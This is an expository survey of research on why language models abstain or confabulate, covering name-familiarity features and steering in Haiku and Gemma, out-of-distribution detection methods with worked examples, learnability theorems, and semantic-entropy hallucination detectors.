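One prompt asked which sport Michael Batkin plays. Haiku apologised and said that it could find no record of a sports figure with that name. When the researchers removed the chat formatting and simply gave it the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with pickleball. The graphs for Batkin and for Michael Jordan suggest the following sequence:

1. The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question is.
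2. The parts of a personal name activate "unfamiliar name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. If the name is familiar, features for that particular person activate "known answer" and "known entity" features.
4. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model gives an answer.

In this account, the model abstains by default, and recognising a name switches that default off. In the Batkin prompt, features related to sport already favoured naming one, but the "can't answer" features outweighed them. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features, Haiku named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed these features in the Jordan prompt, Haiku sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

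The mechanism can fail when the model recognises a name but doesn't know the fact requested. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku gave the title of a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features from the Jordan prompt were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer. Asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and an author of the study, Haiku declined without any intervention, and none of the "known answer" features were active. Karpathy's name was apparently familiar enough to switch off the default refusal, even though the model could not recall one of his papers.

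Lindsey and colleagues present these as case studies and do not estimate how often Haiku's errors arise in this way. They report that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They had to change the features by amounts that were large relative to their normal activations. Activating the "unfamiliar name" features was not enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan. Their graphs take the model's attention weights as given, so they would not show the effect on attention that Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma.

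### Whether ordinary activations have the same effect

Strong steering can change a model's behaviour through mechanisms it does not normally use. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested for this with the same two latents in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They confirmed that the latents separate known from unknown names, with AUROCs of 0.874 for the known-name latent and 0.745 for the unknown-name latent. Steering also worked much as before: raising the unknown-name latent increased abstention on 400 questions from 33% to 79%. The original counting method, which searched the replies for set phrases, would have given 92% instead of 79%.

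The push had raised the latent to about 118, whereas the highest value the researchers saw without intervention was about 32. They therefore ran a second test in which they changed the latent only at the last token of the name. Setting it to 15.5, which is high but within the normal range, increased abstention from 37% to 38.5%, a change small enough to be due to chance. Setting it to 118 increased abstention to 49%.

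Che and Li also exchanged activations between matched questions. The model declined questions about unknown names more often than questions about known ones, by 27.7 percentage points across 148 pairs. If the unknown-name latent produced this difference, copying its value from the question about an unknown name to the matched question about a known name should reproduce it. This copy reproduced only 12% of the difference, and the reverse copy eliminated only 7%. For the known-name latent, the figures were 5% and 20%. None of the four effects was clearly different from zero.

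Part of the explanation is that a single latent carries only a small part of the information. One test used things with two names, such as the game *Battlefield Play4Free* (BFP4F). The model's answers were 11.2 percentage points more accurate when the question used the more common name. Copying the whole hidden state from the common name to the rare one raised accuracy by 10.6 points, nearly as much as using the common name itself. Copying only the known-name latent lowered it by 0.2 points.

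The researchers then tried a broader direction, the difference between the average hidden states for known and unknown names. In Gemma, removing the difference along this direction eliminated 61% of the gap in abstention, but copying it into questions about known names reproduced only 27%. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing it eliminated only 7% of the gap, while copying it reproduced 89%. Removal may have had little effect in Llama because other components carry the same information and compensate for the loss.

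These results are compatible with the sharp fall in abstention that Ferrando and colleagues saw when they removed the unknown-name direction. They removed it from the whole model, while Che and Li replaced its value at one layer and one token. The scale of a removal can greatly change its effect. Che and Li also tested a different direction, which controls whether the model follows an instruction to decline. Removing it at one place lowered refusals by 6 percentage points, while removing it everywhere lowered them by 45.

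Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) present a stronger challenge in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*. They asked Gemma 2 2B about invented things, such as the country Norlandia, and a probe perfectly separated these from real ones at layer 5 and beyond. They also found a latent at layer 22 that fired on 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones. Yet amplifying this latent by up to 50 times did not make the model decline to answer more often. When they pushed hidden states along the average difference between real and invented names, the model declined less often.

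However, their latent comes from a much later layer than the ones Ferrando and colleagues raised, so it has fewer layers left to influence. The invented names were also easy to spot, since the length of the vector representing a name's token before the first layer was enough to separate them from real names with 83% accuracy. A direction based on these names may therefore reflect their unusual spelling as well as the model's lack of knowledge. Galeone and colleagues also measured an angle of about 83 degrees between a direction that detects invented names and one that produces refusals, but they concluded that such an angle does not show whether a behaviour can be steered.

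A newer model gave the opposite result. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, asked Gemma-4-12B about 42 famous Polish athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones. Brzezinka then calculated the average difference in hidden states between the famous athletes and the rest, and shifted the hidden states at one layer along that difference. Shifting them towards "unfamiliar" raised the share of famous athletes the model declined to describe from 24% to 100%. Shifting them towards "familiar" lowered the share of obscure and invented athletes it declined to describe from 73% to zero, and the model invented fluent biographies instead.

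The largest of these pushes was about 39% of the length of the hidden state, compared with about 200% in the original Gemma 2 experiment. Pushes of the same length in random directions made the model's output nonsensical and never made it decline to answer. However, Brzezinka applied the push at every token, including those of the answer, and tested it on the same athletes he had used to calculate the direction. The result shows that a familiarity direction can control abstention in this model, but not how much the model relies on it without intervention.

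A model can distinguish real names from invented ones and still never decline a question. Brzezinka collected 1,600 answers from each of four models to questions about real and invented people and places. A probe separated real from invented names in all four, with AUROCs between 0.859 and 0.934. A classifier given only the spelling reached 0.786, so spelling explains much of the separation but probably not all of it. Three of the models never declined a question. The fourth, Gemma-4-12B, declined between 52% and 64% of questions about real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of questions about cities. Its decisions therefore depend on the type of question as well as on familiarity.

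### What the abstention direction changes

Shifting a model's hidden states along a direction that increases abstention might reduce what the model can recall, or it might only change how the model begins its reply. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, found evidence for the second possibility in Qwen3-1.7B. He used a probe, a sparse autoencoder and direct optimisation to identify three directions associated with declining. When he shifted the hidden states along any of them, the model began its reply with words typical of a refusal on most of the questions it had previously answered wrongly. Only about a third of these replies went on to decline the question, and the rest went back to answering it. Forcing the model to start with the same words, without changing its hidden states, produced the same proportion of refusals.

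Pushing in the opposite direction turned most refusals into wrong answers but did not change answers that were already correct. If the direction had controlled access to stored facts, the push should have produced more correct answers or made some correct answers wrong. In the Gemma 2 experiments, however, the unknown-name latent also changed the attention that retrieves facts, so directions that affect abstention may work in different ways.

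### When every name is familiar

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar names would miss many of a model's errors. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four sizes of Bielik, a family of Polish models, on famous, obscure and invented Polish names. Measurements of the models' internal activity before the first word of the answer separated famous names from invented ones with AUROCs of 0.95 to 1.00, even in the smallest model. This separation did not ensure accurate answers. To test accuracy, Brzezinka asked each model five times to say in one sentence who each of 42 famous athletes was, and counted an athlete as fully correct only if all five answers passed a strict check.

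| Model size (parameters) | Athletes fully correct, strict check | Athletes fully correct, lenient check |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7 billion | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11 billion | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

A typical error was to identify the footballer Robert Lewandowski correctly and then credit him with a world championship he never won. The strict check failed some answers only because they were cut off, so Brzezinka added a lenient one that ignored harmless omissions. By either check, the smallest model recognised almost all the names but could reliably describe few of the people.

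Some obscure questions contain no obscure name. Kazei asked Qwen3-1.7B who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony. The answer is Rod Steiger, but the model confidently named someone else. The award is famous, but the model lacked the link between the award, the year and the winner. It got about two thirds of such questions wrong, although the answers had probably appeared in its training data, and it declined none of them. All 147 of its refusals were on questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all of those questions mentioned a year.

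Ferrando and colleagues also found that predicting errors required a different kind of latent. In an earlier Gemma chat model, they looked for latents whose activation differed between correct and incorrect answers, excluding questions that the model declined. The best latent distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.73. It activated on text about undisclosed or uncertain matters, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. Such a signal could in principle respond to the information requested as well as to the names in the question.

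A user might ask Claude 3.5 Haiku whether the First World War would have broken out if the archduke's car had not taken a wrong turning in Sarajevo. The chat format first activates the "can't answer" features. The words "First World War", "archduke" and "Sarajevo" then activate features for some of the most widely described events in history. If these in turn activate the "known answer" features, as Jordan's name did, the "known answer" features suppress the "can't answer" default. If Haiku also retrieves facts in the way Gemma 2 does, its attention heads can copy relevant material to the start of the answer, such as the assassin's name and the alliances between the powers. The model can then write a fluent reply, although none of these facts settles the question.

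Now suppose the user asks which city the archduke was shot in. The question involves the same people and events, but histories of the war give the answer. Name recognition would respond in nearly the same way to both questions, because the words that make the first one unanswerable, "would" and "if", are not names.

Haiku might still recognise the problem in another way. Its "can't answer" features also activate when it disputes the premise of a question, and other features might respond to speculation about events that never happened. Lindsey and colleagues did not test a question of this kind, but a researcher could do so by comparing the "can't answer" features on the two Sarajevo questions. If the features were equally suppressed on both, whether the model expressed doubt would depend on other parts of its training, including whether it had been rewarded for guessing.

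## Measuring how far a text lies from the training data

The two Sarajevo questions contain nearly the same names, so a detector of familiar names would treat them alike. Other detectors score the whole text by how much it differs from the training data. Researchers call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is unlike a model's training data, and in-distribution otherwise. They first studied OOD detection in image classifiers and later adapted the methods to models that write text.

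### Classifiers and the likelihood paradox

A classifier picks one label from a fixed list. One trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, can choose "dog", "truck", "horse" or one of seven other labels. If someone gives it a photograph of a house number, it still has to pick one of the ten. An early OOD score, the maximum class probability, relies on the classifier being less certain in such cases:

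maximum class probability = max over k of p(k | x)

Here x is the input and p(k | x) is the probability of label k. A low maximum probability suggests that the input is unfamiliar, but a high one doesn't show that it is familiar. The classifier computes a raw score for each label and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. These probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores. With three labels and raw scores of 6, 1 and 0, the first label gets a probability of e⁶ / (e⁶ + e¹ + e⁰), or 0.99, whether the input is a dog or a house number that happens to produce the same scores. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) cites a case in which rotating a handwritten digit made a classifier confidently predict a different digit.

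Generative models seemed able to detect unfamiliar inputs because they estimate p(x), the probability density of the input itself. A developer could reject any input for which p(x) falls below some threshold. Nalisnick and colleagues tested this idea on the image generators of 2018. They measured density in bits per dimension, the average number of bits needed to encode each number in an image. Lower values mean that the model assigns the image a higher density.

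| Model trained on | New images of the same kind | Images of another kind |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 2.96 | 1.83 (handwritten digits) |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) |

Both models gave the unfamiliar images a higher probability than the familiar ones. Two other types of generator did the same, and averaging five separately trained models made no difference. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give the photographs a higher probability than the house numbers.

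A one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose the training data are numbers scattered around 0 with a standard deviation of 10, and a model has learned this distribution perfectly. Its density is highest at 0. A second source that produces only numbers very close to 0 will therefore get a higher average density than the training data, even though it behaves quite differently. For two sources with the same mean, Nalisnick and colleagues derived an approximation that, in one dimension, reads:

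average log p(new) − average log p(training) ≈ ½ × c × (variance of new − variance of training)

The number c is the curvature of log p at the mean, which is negative because log p peaks there. If the new data vary less than the training data, the bracket is also negative, so the product is positive. In the example, c is −1/100 and the variances are 1 and 100, so the new data have an advantage of about 0.5.

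Images of house numbers have roughly the same average colours as the CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less, so the researchers describe them as sitting "inside of" the training data. This explanation predicts that making images greyer will raise their probability, because it reduces their variance, and the researchers confirmed that it does. The model also gave images of a single uniform colour a far higher probability than any photograph (0.589 bits per dimension). The formula is approximate, and the full derivation covers a simplified version of one type of model.

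Text can produce the same paradox. A page that repeats one line five hundred times is easy to predict after the first few repetitions, even if no training document looks like it. One remedy is to subtract whatever makes a text easy for any model. The likelihood ratio compares the model with a background model trained on broader data:

likelihood ratio = log p(x) − log p₀(x)

Both models assign the repeated line a high probability, so most of its advantage cancels out. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) points out two drawbacks for large language models: running a second model takes a lot of computation, and the method assumes that the background model covers every kind of unusual input.

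### Distances between hidden states

Instead of using the probability of the text, a detector can use the model's hidden states. A common method averages the hidden states of all the tokens into a single list of numbers z, called an embedding. The developer computes embeddings for many training texts, then their mean μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. The Mahalanobis distance of a new text, in the squared form used for this purpose, is:

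MD(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ makes a departure count for more in directions where the training texts differ little from one another. The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to a second, background set of texts:

RMD(z) = MD(z) − MD₀(z)

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, the first reflecting the text's length and the second its subject. The training texts have mean (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 3 in length and 1 in subject. The background texts have mean (0, 3) and a standard deviation of 3 in both. The two numbers are uncorrelated in both sets, so the Mahalanobis distance can be found by dividing each number's squared difference from the mean by its variance and adding the two results.

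| Point | Ordinary distance from training mean | MD | MD₀ | RMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (3, 0) | 3 | 9/9 = 1 | 9/9 + 9/9 = 2 | −1 |
| B = (0, 3) | 3 | 9/1 = 9 | 0 | 9 |
| C = (9, 0) | 9 | 81/9 = 9 | 81/9 + 9/9 = 10 | −1 |

A and B are equally far from the training mean, but B's score is nine times as high because the training texts rarely differ that much in subject. C covers the usual subject but is extremely long, and its Mahalanobis distance is as large as B's. The relative distance separates B from C because C's length is just as unusual among the background texts.

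Direction also matters in real embeddings. Ganguly and colleagues fitted both kinds of distance to harmless prompts and used them to detect toxic text, with an AUROC of 0.944 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.733 for ordinary distance. They also found that 90% of the harmless embeddings lay in a thin shell around the mean. A text at the mean would therefore be unusual, yet its Mahalanobis distance would be zero. This is a version of the likelihood paradox, because for a normal distribution, −log p(z) equals half of MD(z) plus a constant.

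### Summaries and translations

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) applied these distances to models that write text in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*. Their first model was trained on BBC stories to summarise news articles. They tested whether a detector could distinguish other BBC stories from CNN and Daily Mail articles, articles from 38 other publications, Reddit posts, forum threads and chat conversations. Their second model translated English into French. For each model, they fitted one distribution to the training examples and another to a large sample of web text.

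For comparison, they used perplexity, which is low when the model gave its own output a high probability. It rises and falls with

−(1/T) Σ log p(yₜ | earlier output, x)

where x is the input, T is the number of tokens in the output and yₜ is the token at position t.

| Score for the summariser's output | CNN and Daily Mail | Reddit posts | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.424 | 0.909 | 0.851 |
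| Mahalanobis distance | 0.944 | 0.985 | 0.985 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.958 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

These figures are AUROCs. The perplexity score for CNN and the Daily Mail is below 0.5, so the model tended to be more confident on these articles than on BBC stories. It was sometimes confident in useless summaries, and a common one for CNN articles was "All images are copyrighted". In translation, the relative distance between inputs detected film subtitles with an AUROC of 0.969, while perplexity scored 0.359.

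### Keeping the individual tokens

Averaging all the hidden states of a text can hide what is unusual about it. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with texts of two tokens, each with a hidden state of two numbers. The hidden states lie near (1, 1) and (−1, −1) in familiar texts, and near (−1, 1) and (1, −1) in unfamiliar ones. Both pairs average to (0, 0), so a distance computed from the average can't distinguish unfamiliar texts from familiar ones.

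Their method, AP-OOD, replaces the plain average with a weighted one. It learns a direction w and gives each token s, with hidden state zₛ, a weight aₛ that grows with its score along w:

aₛ = exp(β w·zₛ) / Σ exp(β w·zᵣ)

The sum runs over all tokens r in the text, and β controls how strongly the weights favour high-scoring tokens. The detector adds up the weighted token scores and compares the total with the same quantity for the whole training set. With w = (1, 1) and β = 1, the familiar tokens score 2 and −2 and get weights of 0.98 and 0.02, for a total of 1.93. The unfamiliar tokens both score 0, so their total is 0. The squared difference from the training set's total is about 3.7 for the unfamiliar text and zero for the familiar text. The full method sums these squared differences over many learned directions. When β is 0, all tokens get equal weight, and the method can reproduce the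 ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

Hofmann and colleagues repeated most of the 2022 summarisation tests. AP-OOD, using the hidden states of the input, reached an AUROC of 0.975 for CNN and the Daily Mail, compared with 0.690 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.758 for the strongest competitor, a neural network method called Deep SVDD. With each detector's threshold set to accept 95% of familiar texts, Deep SVDD wrongly accepted an average of 27.8% of unfamiliar texts across four collections, while AP-OOD wrongly accepted 4.7%.

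AP-OOD also had the best averages in translation, but it still wrongly accepted 70.4% of unfamiliar texts there, compared with 77.1% for perplexity. The researchers think perplexity works better in translation than in summarisation because there are fewer acceptable outputs. An article has many acceptable summaries, so a model can be uncertain about its wording even when it handles the article well. Uncertainty is a better sign that the model is doing badly when it translates a sentence, because fewer wordings are acceptable.

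AP-OOD can also learn from examples of unfamiliar text, and its results improved as researchers supplied more of them. But these examples may not resemble the unfamiliar texts the detector is later used on, and it would then be operating far from its own training data.

### Unfamiliar inputs and unreliable answers

In these tests, a detector succeeds if it identifies which collection a text came from, whether or not the model handled the text well. Ren and colleagues also measured the quality of the model's output, so the detector's results can be compared with it. For translation they used BLEURT, an automatic quality score that usually falls between 0 and 1.

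| Texts translated | AUROC of relative distance | Quality (BLEURT) |
|---|---|---|
| Held out from the training collection | – | 0.674 |
| Law | 0.389 | 0.781 |
| News, 2014 | 0.798 | 0.731 |
| Medicine | 0.840 | 0.643 |
| News discussions, 2015 | 0.863 | 0.671 |
| Reddit comments | 0.943 | 0.565 |
| Koran | 0.957 | 0.491 |
| Information technology | 0.959 | 0.588 |
| Film subtitles | 0.969 | 0.552 |

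The four collections that were easiest to detect also had the worst translations, so distance is useful as a broad warning. But a developer who rejected every unfamiliar text would lose some good translations. The detector flagged the 2014 news fairly reliably, yet translations of that news scored higher than those of the held-out texts, though slightly lower on BLEU, an older measure. The news discussions were even easier to detect, and their translations were about as good as those of the held-out texts.

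Legal texts came from a different collection, but they scored as more familiar than the held-out texts by relative distance. They shared more of their vocabulary with the training data than any other outside collection did, and the model translated them best of all. For these texts, the distance predicted translation quality better than the label "out-of-distribution" did.

Distance is much worse at finding bad answers to familiar inputs. Human raters scored 100 summaries from each of four collections, and Ren and colleagues computed the rank correlation between these ratings and each detector's score. Among BBC stories, the correlation was 0.256 for perplexity but only 0.053 for the relative distance between outputs, which could easily be chance. Among chats, distance did better, with a correlation of 0.314 compared with 0.068 for perplexity.

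Perplexity therefore helps to rank outputs on familiar material, while distance from the training data shows when material is so unfamiliar that perplexity becomes unreliable. Across all four collections, the sum of the two rankings had a correlation of 0.415 with human ratings, compared with 0.300 for perplexity alone and 0.385 for distance alone.

The same distinction applies to questions put to a chatbot. A model that has learned to add can get an unfamiliar sum right, but Qwen3-1.7B got the question about the 1968 Academy Award wrong even though it resembles many others about film prizes. Common misconceptions are even harder to detect this way. If someone asks whether people use only ten per cent of their brains, a false "yes" may closely match sentences in the training text, so both the question and the answer may look ordinary.

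### OOD scores for errors in reasoning

*From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) used OOD scores to predict wrong answers directly. The method starts from the fact that a language model is a kind of classifier whose classes are the tokens in its vocabulary, of which there may be more than a hundred thousand. The model's last layer holds a list of weights w_v for each token v. To choose the next token, the model multiplies the final hidden state z by each list, adds a constant b_v, and in the simplest case picks the token with the highest total.

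The researchers adapted two scores from image classification. The first, called NCI, measures how closely the hidden state points towards the weights of the top token. The second, called fDBD, measures how far the hidden state would have to move before another token c tied with the top token t:

distance to the boundary = |(w_t − w_c)·z + (b_t − b_c)| / ‖w_t − w_c‖

The bars ‖ ‖ denote the length of a vector. The detector averages this distance over the most likely alternatives, adjusts it for the size of the hidden state, and averages the result over every token in the answer. If the final average is small, slight changes to the hidden states would have produced different tokens, which the researchers take as a sign that the answer is likely wrong.

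They tested the scores on multiple-choice questions about common sense (CSQA), school mathematics problems with numerical answers (GSM8K) and multiple-choice algebra problems (AQuA). Each model wrote out its reasoning before answering. They compared the scores with ten earlier methods, including perplexity, asking the model whether its answer was true, and comparing several answers to the same question. The table gives the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones.

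| Model and score | CSQA | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, best earlier method | 0.660 | 0.743 | 0.729 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, NCI | 0.661 | 0.763 | 0.744 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, fDBD | 0.692 | 0.764 | 0.762 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, best earlier method | 0.680 | 0.762 | 0.742 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, NCI | 0.716 | 0.758 | 0.782 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, fDBD | 0.725 | 0.772 | 0.782 |

The boundary distance did best or tied for best in every column, although it beat the strongest earlier method by only 1 to 5 percentage points. The researchers chose the number of alternative tokens using other questions from each benchmark. Computing the scores requires only one answer and adds about 2% to the time needed to generate it. Users need a detector that predicts errors, but this is harder than recognizing unfamiliar collections, and the AUROCs here are well below the 0.99 that detectors reach on that task.

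These scores may no longer measure distance from the training data. The original versions used the average hidden state over the training set, which is impractical to compute for a large language model. Liu and colleagues replaced it with the point where all tokens' scores are as close to equal as possible. In Llama-3.2-3B, this point is zero, and NCI reduces to the top token's score divided by the length of the hidden state, a calculation that doesn't use the training data. When they instead used the average hidden state over CSQA's training questions, the AUROC on CSQA fell from 0.661 to 0.628. The scores are therefore better understood as measures of how decisively the model chose its words.

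A model can also choose decisively and be wrong. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, NCI had an AUROC of 0.682 with Llama, and perplexity had 0.638. NCI's advantage can also shrink on trivia questions, such as the one about the Egyptian poet's home town, because their answers are only a few tokens long and leave few steps to average over.

### What counts as in-distribution for a language model

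The BBC summariser had a clear training distribution because its developers trained it for one task on one publisher's articles. Chatbots have no such clear distribution. Hofmann and colleagues note that developers often keep the training data secret, that the data are so broad that text outside them is hard to find, and that training in several phases makes it unclear which data define the distribution.

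How far a text lies from the training data can depend on the training phase. The question about the archduke's wrong turn is probably close to the pretraining data of most models, but it may be far from their scored prompts, which for Olmo 3 were about half mathematics and coding.

A researcher could measure this difference with the relative Mahalanobis distance, fitting one distribution to the embeddings of the scored prompts and a background distribution to those of ordinary pretraining text. A high score for the Sarajevo question would mean that it resembled pretraining text more than it resembled the scored prompts. The score would not show that the model lacked competence, because training on one subject can improve answers in another, but the researcher could check whether it predicted errors on questions that do have known answers.

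Whoever fits the detector decides what counts as in-distribution. Ganguly and colleagues fitted theirs to about 40,000 harmless prompts so that toxic text would count as out-of-distribution, although pretraining data usually contains plenty of toxic text. A detector for factual competence would need a reference set of facts that the model can recall, and even then it might respond to the wrong feature. A question about where an invented cyclist was born differs from the same question about a real cyclist only in the name. If the detector averages over all the tokens, the shared words can outweigh that difference.

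### Formal limits

Fang (2022) asked in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* whether any algorithm could learn to detect out-of-distribution inputs from in-distribution examples alone. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extended the results in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*.

In their framework, an algorithm A receives a sample S of n in-distribution examples with their labels and produces a detector A(S). The detector then meets a mixture D of in-distribution and OOD inputs in unknown proportions. It has to label the first kind correctly and flag the second. Its risk R_D is its average loss on the mixture. OOD detection is learnable if some algorithm satisfies

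average over S of [R_D(A(S)) − lowest possible R_D] ≤ ε(n), where ε(n) → 0 as n grows

for every mixture under consideration. The lowest possible risk is the lowest that any detector of the chosen type could achieve, so the definition allows for mixtures on which even the best detector makes mistakes.

If every mixture is allowed, no algorithm can meet this standard, except in the trivial case where all the available detectors flag the same inputs. The difficulty comes from overlap, where the same input could come from either source. Suppose a tenth of the training questions are about the First World War. In one scenario, the OOD questions are all about other subjects, so the best detector accepts questions about the war. In another, the OOD questions are these same war questions and make up nearly everything users ask, so the best detector flags them. The training data contain no OOD examples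 and are therefore identical in both scenarios, so the algorithm produces the same detector in both. That detector can't be the best one in both scenarios, however much training data the algorithm has.

Ruling out overlap does not always solve the problem. Fang and colleagues prove that detection remains unlearnable under three further assumptions:

- for every input, at least one available detector would flag it;
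- the detectors have finite VC dimension, a standard limit on how flexibly they can divide inputs into two groups;
- there is no upper limit on how many different inputs a detector can accept as familiar.

Many neural networks of fixed size meet the second assumption, which is normally enough to make ordinary classification learnable. But it hinders OOD detection, because OOD inputs could lie in any gap between the training examples, and a detector of limited flexibility cannot exclude every gap. Detection can become learnable if the number of possible inputs is finite, but in the simplest case the available detectors must include almost every way of dividing the inputs. The number of texts of limited length is finite, but far too large for this to be practical.

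The results are more encouraging in narrower settings. If there are finitely many possible in-distribution sources and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when each source has a single detector that performs nearly as well as possible both on that source and on every kind of OOD input that might accompany it. This condition can hold when in-distribution and OOD inputs are clearly different, such as images of different objects in different styles. Fang and colleagues conclude that developers should design different detectors for different situations rather than expect one to work everywhere.

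*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that some of the negative results depend on a demanding definition of success. Fang's definition uses a single ε(n) for every mixture, so the same number of examples must be enough for all of them. Garov and Chaudhuri also consider non-uniform learnability, which roughly means that harder cases may need more examples. Several problems that are unlearnable under Fang's definition are learnable under this weaker one, and the paper provides algorithms for them.

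These theorems are about recognising where an input came from without any OOD examples to train on. They do not rule out predicting whether a model's answer will be right. For that task, a developer can train a detector on both right and wrong answers, provided someone can grade them.

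## Uncertainty across a model's answers, and errors made with confidence

Without marked answers, a developer can still look for signs of uncertainty in what the model writes. Chatbots usually pick each token partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Suppose someone asks a model three times where the Egyptian poet came from, and it answers Luxor, Tanta and Aswan. At least two of these answers are wrong, and the model is probably guessing.

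### Probability and wording

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so long answers tend to score lower than short ones. Perplexity corrects for this by averaging over the tokens, but it still mixes uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about how to phrase them. A model that always names Paris as the capital of France can still divide its probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris".

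Counting different answers has the same flaw. If a model answers ten times and uses those three wordings four, three and three times, a program that compares only the text will count three different answers.

### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, proposed measuring uncertainty over meanings instead. They wanted to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. Asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, for example, a model sometimes gives the right protein variant (KRAS G12C) and sometimes a wrong one (G12D), depending only on the random numbers used to pick tokens. Their procedure has four steps:

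1. Sample several answers to the question, usually ten, at a setting that keeps them varied.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which another language model decides.
3. Estimate the probability p(c) of each meaning c by adding up the probabilities of the answers in its group and rescaling so that the groups total 1. A simpler "discrete" version uses the share of samples in each group, so it works even when the developer cannot see token probabilities.
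4. Compute the entropy of these probabilities.

semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

The discrete version gives these values for ten samples, in nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms:

| Samples per meaning | Calculation | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 × 0 | 0 |
| 6, 3 and 1 | 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 2.30 | 0.90 |
| 1 each for ten meanings | 10 × 0.1 × 2.30 | 2.30 |

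The ten answers about Paris fall into one group and score 0. Without grouping, they would score 1.09, which is higher than the 0.90 for a model whose answers are split among three meanings.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets. It predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping answers by meaning and 0.687 for a correctness probe. The grouping sometimes fails. For example, when a model gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in others, the method treated these as different meanings and raised a false alarm.

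For longer texts, the researchers split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 separate claims. A language model wrote questions that each claim might answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. Each claim's score was the average entropy over its questions. This worked better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true.

The formula does not measure correctness. A model that names Sydney as Australia's capital all ten times scores zero, just as it would for ten correct answers. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not cover errors of this kind, such as misconceptions learned from the training text. Similarly, a semantic entropy of zero on the question about the archduke's wrong turn would show only that the model keeps reaching the same verdict.

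### Estimating semantic entropy from hidden states

Sampling five to ten extra answers multiplies the computation needed for every question. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained a linear probe to estimate semantic entropy from a single hidden state. For each training question, they sampled ten answers, computed the semantic entropy and labelled it high or low, using the cut-off that made the values within each group as similar as possible. They then fitted the probe to the hidden state at the end of one answer, or at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. Neither the labelling nor the fitting requires answers marked for correctness.

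The probes separated high from low entropy with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95. Some of the highest scores came from a biomedical question set with many yes-or-no questions, whose answers have few possible meanings, so a probe could do well just by recognising the type of question. Another test gives better evidence that the probes follow the model's uncertainty. The researchers gave the model a passage containing the answer to each trivia question, which raised the accuracy of Llama-2-7B from 26% to 78% and lowered its average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates fell too, although its training questions had no such passages.

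These probes predicted error about as well as correctness probes did on familiar question sets. On sets left out of the training data, their AUROC was on average 2 to 11 percentage points higher than that of the correctness probes. They predicted error less well than semantic entropy computed from ten samples.

### Comparisons in 2025 and 2026

Many earlier tests of semantic entropy marked answers with ROUGE, which counts words shared with a reference answer and can fail a correct answer for being phrased differently. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) marked the answers again with a language model that agreed much better with human judges. For one model on questions from Google searches, the AUROC of perplexity fell from 0.852 to 0.584, and that of semantic entropy fell from 0.836 to 0.729. Semantic entropy still had the highest average AUROC of the six methods for both models tested (0.760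 and 0.712), but simple rules based on answer length could match or beat it.

Repeated sampling may also be unnecessary in many cases. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) describes a score that combines the average and maximum token entropy of a single answer. Across eight question sets and ten models, the score's results were statistically indistinguishable from those of methods that sample several answers.

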